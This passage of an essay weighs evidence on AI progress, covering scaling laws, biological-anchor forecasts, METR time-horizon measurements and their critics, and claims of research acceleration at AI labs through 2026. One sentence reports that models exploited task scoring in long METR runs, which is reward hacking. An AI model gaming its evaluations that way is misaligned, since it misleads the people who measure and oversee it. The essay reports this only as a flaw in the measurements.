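But human inventions also matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so the total is about 44-fold over six years. Much of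 the data work was cleaning and selecting web pages. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick the most useful pages.

This is hardly the discovery of a missing ingredient of the mind. Patel and Han also think the work on models was valuable mainly because it made much larger amounts of computation usable. As networks grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and communication between chips slows training down. Improvements that remove these obstacles are indispensable in large experiments, even though they look minor in small ones.

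Many of the most important inventions are scale-dependent algorithms, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines as those that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help more as the runs grow. The transformer is the best example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports how researchers compared it with the LSTM, the recurrent network that it largely replaced. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer matched the effect of using 6 times as much computation at about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated to about 91 times for the computation that the transformer's inventors used in 2017. Someone who had compared the two designs only in tiny experiments would therefore have badly underrated the transformer.

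So better algorithms weaken the case for scaling when it assumes that computation alone drives progress, and they count against forecasts that treat a particular number of operations as the threshold for human-level AI. But they also support the expectation that models will keep improving even if chips, money or text become scarce, because there are several ways to lower the loss and developers have so far kept finding them. Since many algorithms help only at large scale, we can't neatly separate their contribution from that of scale.

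The improvements are relevant to the dispute over transformers if they leave the design in place, as better filters for web pages and more stable training methods do. Patel and Han caution that developers can't keep filtering a fixed stock of text for ever, so further gains may depend on how well models learn from text written by other models. Patel and Han's experiments didn't test this.

### The brain's computation as a yardstick

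Scaling laws relate loss to computation but don't indicate how much computation human-level intelligence takes. Some forecasters have tried to estimate that amount from biology. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (She also co-wrote METR's analysis of the 2026 loss figures.) By transformative AI she meant systems that affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

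Cotra started from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, that a computer could probably match what the brain does with about 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 was plausible. Cotra then considered several "anchors", each a different guess at how much computation training would need.

The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does in its first thirty years. That is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is about 10^24 operations. The highest is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since neurons first evolved, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave the lowest anchor 5% of the weight and the highest 10%. About two thirds went to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as the brain, and used machine-learning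 experience to estimate how much data it would need. She kept back 10% in case none of the anchors was right.

Cotra turned operations into dates by estimating how fast hardware would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on one training run, and how fast algorithms would improve. This gave about an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. In 2022 she changed her own estimate to about 2040, partly because AI had advanced faster than she expected.

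It is too early to judge the date Cotra forecast, but we can check her inputs. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. With halving every two and a half years, the requirement falls about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. With halving every eight months, at the slow end of the recent estimates, it falls about 500-fold. Her forecast was therefore much too cautious about algorithms. The models of 2026 also used surprisingly little computation for what they could do, by the standard of most of her anchors. A training run of 10^26 operations is a hundred times the childhood anchor, but the evolutionary anchor is a thousand trillion times larger than that run.

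Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued mainly that brains and computers use their resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Cotra's anchors partly support him, since they range from 10^24 to 10^41 and the resulting forecast depends almost entirely on how they are weighted. But a forecaster who rejects these estimates still needs some idea of how much computation is enough. The brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so even a rough, uncertain comparison with it seems better than none.

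Forecasts like Cotra's use the brain only as a measure of how much computation a machine might need, much as Kokotajlo's comparison with aeroplanes uses the power of bird muscle. People who argue from the complexity of the brain sometimes misread these forecasts as a claim that transformers resemble brains. Mistakes about the brain's structure would matter if the forecasts used it as a design to copy, but a machine can use as much computation as a brain and have nothing else in common with it.

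This difference determines how much a discovery in neuroscience could undermine the forecast. Suppose neurons are so intricate that the brain does a hundred times as much computation as Carlsmith thought. If the computation required halves every eight months, better algorithms would make up that factor in about four and a half years, so the forecast would move back by that much but otherwise stand. If thinking instead requires some mechanism in the brain that no transformer can reproduce or replace, extra computation would not help, and dates based on the brain's computation would not apply to transformers.

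Cotra's method can't rule out a mechanism of that kind, because she assumes that some trainable network will work once it is large enough. She assigns a 10% probability to all of her anchors being wrong, which only loosely covers this possibility.

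## What was predicted of language models and what they have done since

Sceptics and believers in scaling have both made predictions that we can now check. Douglas Hofstadter predicted early on, in 1979, that any program able to beat a grandmaster would be intelligent enough in other ways to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue beat grandmasters but couldn't even play checkers. Scott Alexander gives this as an example of how much AI has done without general intelligence. Hofstadter's mistake is also a warning against inferring general intelligence from one success.

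### Marcus and Alexander on GPT-4

In 2022 Alexander pointed out that newer GPT models had fixed most of the errors Gary Marcus had listed in older ones. Marcus replied that the models still had no internal model of the world and were only matching patterns in more text. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same design as GPT-3 and more data, he and his colleague Ernest Davis would find many failures in its reasoning about physical events, time and causes within a day.

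Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. Marcus probably would have, since Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning about new problems. But both men predicted that result, so it wouldn't have favoured either man's view. They disagreed about whether larger models would eventually stop making such errors. Alexander asked his readers to suppose that GPT-2 could answer 20% of all the reasoning questions one might ask a person, and GPT-3 could answer 40%. Since Marcus could not name a kind of question that no later model would answer, Alexander saw no reason for progress to stop before 100%.

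Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have, so silly mistakes are poor evidence that a system lacks a whole ability.

He then gave probabilities for five predictions:

1. Before 2030, a language model will be significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97%).
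2. Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and might for example beat a ten-year-old (66%).
3. The first system that most people accept as AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%).
4. It will also do without the symbolic systems that Marcus wants people to add (66%).
5. It will need no further paradigm shift at all (40%).

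The first prediction has come true. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus called Anthropic's Claude Code "a real advance" and said the company's Mythos model was very good at coding compared with its predecessors. The deadline for the second prediction is three years away. Models that beat most adults at the games in ARC-AGI-3 could probably beat a ten-year-old at Marcus's questions, but making "few or no" embarrassing errors is a stricter test.

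The other three predictions can't be scored until AGI arrives, and people may disagree about the fourth even then. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and thinks this vindicates his approach. The tools clearly help, but a transformer that writes and runs a program uses the tool much as a person uses a calculator. This supports Marcus's view less than building symbolic rules into the network would. The fifth prediction is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Alexander allowed for about as much change as AI had undergone since 2015, a period that includes the invention of the transformer.

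### Forecasts from 2025

OpenAI forecast in late 2025 that AI would make modest discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. The forecast was too cautious, because AI had solved famous open problems by the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI also set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company says it has met this goal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a proof that outsiders can check, because OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the result.

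Progress at first fell behind Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. Another commenter cited a curve from the scenario on which models would succeed at four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks, which the commenter called strong evidence against the curve. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. The curve was only a few months too early on this measure, though Naam rejects the scenario for other reasons.

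About three quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. This prediction is harder to judge because it had no date and because the models of 2026 improved through new training methods as well as scale. If one of their successors reaches human level, the respondents can reasonably say that it no longer uses the approaches of early 2025.

### The time-horizon measure

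Most forecasts need a way to compare models of very different ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. METR, where most of them worked, hired skilled programmers and other specialists to do a range of tasks and timed how long they took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

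As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers run each model six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

GPT-5 succeeded on 50% of tasks that take 137 minutes (h) and 80% of tasks that take about 25 minutes. Those two points give b as about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

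The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not as a single long task. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can differ from one task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

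The figures in this table up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
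| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

METR has changed its set of tasks since it first tested GPT-5, which probably explains why Lee's figure is higher than 2 hours 17 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks the model couldn't do, so it couldn't set a good upper limit on the horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

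In April 2026, Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks in 2027, but they did so by November 2026. Faisal reports that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The table's figure of "about a work week" comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for which METR added much longer tasks. For most of the new tasks, METR has only estimated how long people would take, so this figure is less solid than the table's early entries.

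### Objections to the time horizon

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low standard. He says reliability has always been the main problem with these models, and that the METR graph doesn't address it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%.

An eightfold difference is three doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about eleven months after the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% mostly delays the dates. Requiring 99% has a much bigger effect. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives a horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't have enough short tasks to measure this properly.

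The objection is more serious when nobody checks the results before they are used. A programmer who can quickly spot a bad result loses little by throwing it away, but a company that sends results straight to customers has no chance to do that. Trying again doesn't always help, because the model fails some tasks every time. The objection is about how far we can trust a model with long tasks, and it doesn't support the claim that models can't do them.

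Marcus also warns against assuming the curve will continue forever. A baby may double in weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate until college. The warning is right, and shortages of energy, chips or checkable tasks could slow progress. But a useful forecast would also have to include when the slowdown will come.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR's tasks. A program can score all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working or competing with others. When METR rated the tasks in its original study for messiness, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, and he has a good case because the messier tasks are more like real work. However, the models in that study date from before the spring of 2025, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do.

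Witkin also criticizes the human times. METR had roughly three successful attempts per task, mostly by people it found through its employees' professional contacts, and it paid them by the hour, though with bonuses for speed. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps the same slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

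Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was less impressive than it looks in the table, and the later steps were more impressive than they look.

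Metavert reports that when METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours, it rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, because the model had exploited the scoring.

### Open problems in mathematics

The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reports that by September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about ninety years. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture, two of the best-known open questions in theoretical computer science.

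One such result is enough to refute the claim that no language model can do original mathematics, assuming the model that produced it is still a transformer in the broad sense. The failure rate doesn't matter here, because a model that tried 1,000 open problems and solved only three could still solve open problems. The results also count against the view that models only remix what people have written, unless "remix" includes finding a proof that nobody had found before.

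Marcus's lists of errors are weaker evidence of what language models can't do than successes are of what they can do. The lists showed what particular models got wrong, and a later model could get the same things right.

A proof is much weaker evidence of generality. A critic could accept all of these proofs and still think no language model could run a company for ten years. To show that a model is general, we'd need to test it on a fair sample of human cognitive work. If it succeeded at all 100 tasks chosen at random from that work, we could be about 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 3% of such tasks. Nobody has such a sample. Researchers mostly test models on tasks that a program can score, and these may be the tasks that suit the models best.

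### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work rather than from designed tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

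The agents' success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents get better. If so, the agents improved more than the figures suggest. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

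According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff still gave people most of the credit for the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

METR studied Anthropic from inside the company between August and October 2026. In a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the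 year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, but they can be consistent with a doubling for the whole company. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on waiting for experiments to run, the project takes 54% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

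The report has serious weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, who said this was because the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. A twofold speed-up with human researchers in charge is also still far from AI doing the research by itself.

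### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can score, so it is hard to use for training models to choose research directions, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was good. METR therefore added some tasks that need judgement to its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

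Models made some progress on the first task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't fit a trend to them.

AI agents are also weak at deciding which research is worth doing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all sure this would stay true for long. TechRadar also lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things agents still struggle with. People may overrate their own judgement, so these opinions are weaker evidence than METR's tests, but they support the same conclusion.

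Forecasts depend heavily on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that no law governs what models can do, was not surprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's more creative tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Good ideas can be hard to find even where progress is easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% cost them roughly $2,500 of work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The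 contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Naam has tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. By his figures, estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively, and the AI 2027 scenario's estimate is too high by a factor of more than 100.

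Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task. Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows the particular field could be up to ten times faster, but even the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because horizons inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. This growth is a better argument than the size of the gap, since a constant gap would only delay the forecasts. It suggests that progress on benchmarks is carrying over less and less to real work, though four months is a short period to judge from.

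### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The people who expect very rapid progress now give dates that can be checked soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seems likely in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2022 expected transformative AI around 2040, said some evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mother Jones adds that most people who worry about such risks think the risks are probably a few years away.

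Naam thinks such forecasts rely on charts that badly overstate what AI does at work. Marcus sees no reason to believe AI is close to being fully general. In May he expected Mythos to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of work people do online. He also expected AI to be able to replace few whole jobs, at least for now.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence. They differ mainly on whether skill at checkable tasks will be enough to speed up research, or whether the need for human judgement will hold it back. The sceptics will have been wrong about this if models take over the choice of experiments at Anthropic in 2027 and progress speeds up again, and right if agents finish most day-long tasks by then but people still have nearly all the good ideas.

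### Whether AI has already reached human level

OpenAI has claimed that we have entered the AGI era, Live Science reported in its coverage of GPT-6 Astra's results. There is a serious case for this. The best models solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, play unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and finish many software tasks that take a professional a week. No single person can do all of these things. We call people intelligent even though they are bad at most specialised work, and a supporter can argue that we should judge machines the same way. A system could also count as a "competent" AGI under Google DeepMind's standard while being poor at several tasks.

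Opponents point to things ordinary workers can do and models can't. An accountant who joins a firm gets better at the job over the years, notices when a client has asked the wrong question, and can usually tell which of two plans is more sensible. ARC Prize, whose hardest test the new models have solved, says it isn't calling them AGI. OpenAI's own goals are also evidence against the claim, because it aims to build an automated researcher by 2028 and would already have one if its systems could do everything a capable researcher does.

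Some of this dispute is about how to define human-level intelligence. The Indian Express describes AGI as AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Suppose a system beats capable people at 60 tasks out of 100, matches them at 20 and does much worse at the other 20. It meets that definition, but not a stricter one that requires doing at least as well as a capable person across the whole range. The models of December 2026 don't meet the stricter definition because they are still clearly worse than people at learning over long periods and at some kinds of judgement.
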